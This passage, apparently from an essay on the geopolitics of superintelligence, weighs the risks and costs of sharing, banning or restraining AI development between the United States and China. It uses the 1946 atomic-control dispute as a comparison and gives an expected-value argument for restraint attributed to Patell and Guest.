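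Disagreement over who makes concessions first can also wreck such an agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to dispose of its atomic bombs once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first, and they never agreed. A leader in AI would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it stopped its own research, and China would want the research to stop before it let inspectors in.

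Critics can object that all three policies concede too much. Sharing could hand an authoritarian rival an advantage that democracies had worked to gain. Under a ban, the leader would give up its lead and the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, the United States would be making these sacrifices to remove a danger that didn't exist, although preventing a war over a mistaken belief could still have some value.

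Restraint is a smaller concession, because the leader could keep its lead in AI and most of the benefits. Patell and Guest answer the objection by pointing out that the purpose of restraint is to protect the United States from attack. They note that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war. Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm and restraint made it ten percentage points less likely, a benefit of 10 units. If the United States had a 25 per cent chance of getting a monopoly, giving up the option to destroy its rivals would be worthwhile unless it valued that option at more than 40 units.

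This calculation covers only a promise to leave rivals their independence. Patell and Guest warn that once the United States had ways to bind itself, its adversaries might threaten war to demand other commitments. China could ask for a veto over American arms sales to Taiwan, for instance, and would have more reason to press for one if the United States had given way before. The more speculative measures would also require the United States to give up some of its sovereignty. Patell and Guest think the country is very unlikely to agree to that today, and they aren't sure it should.
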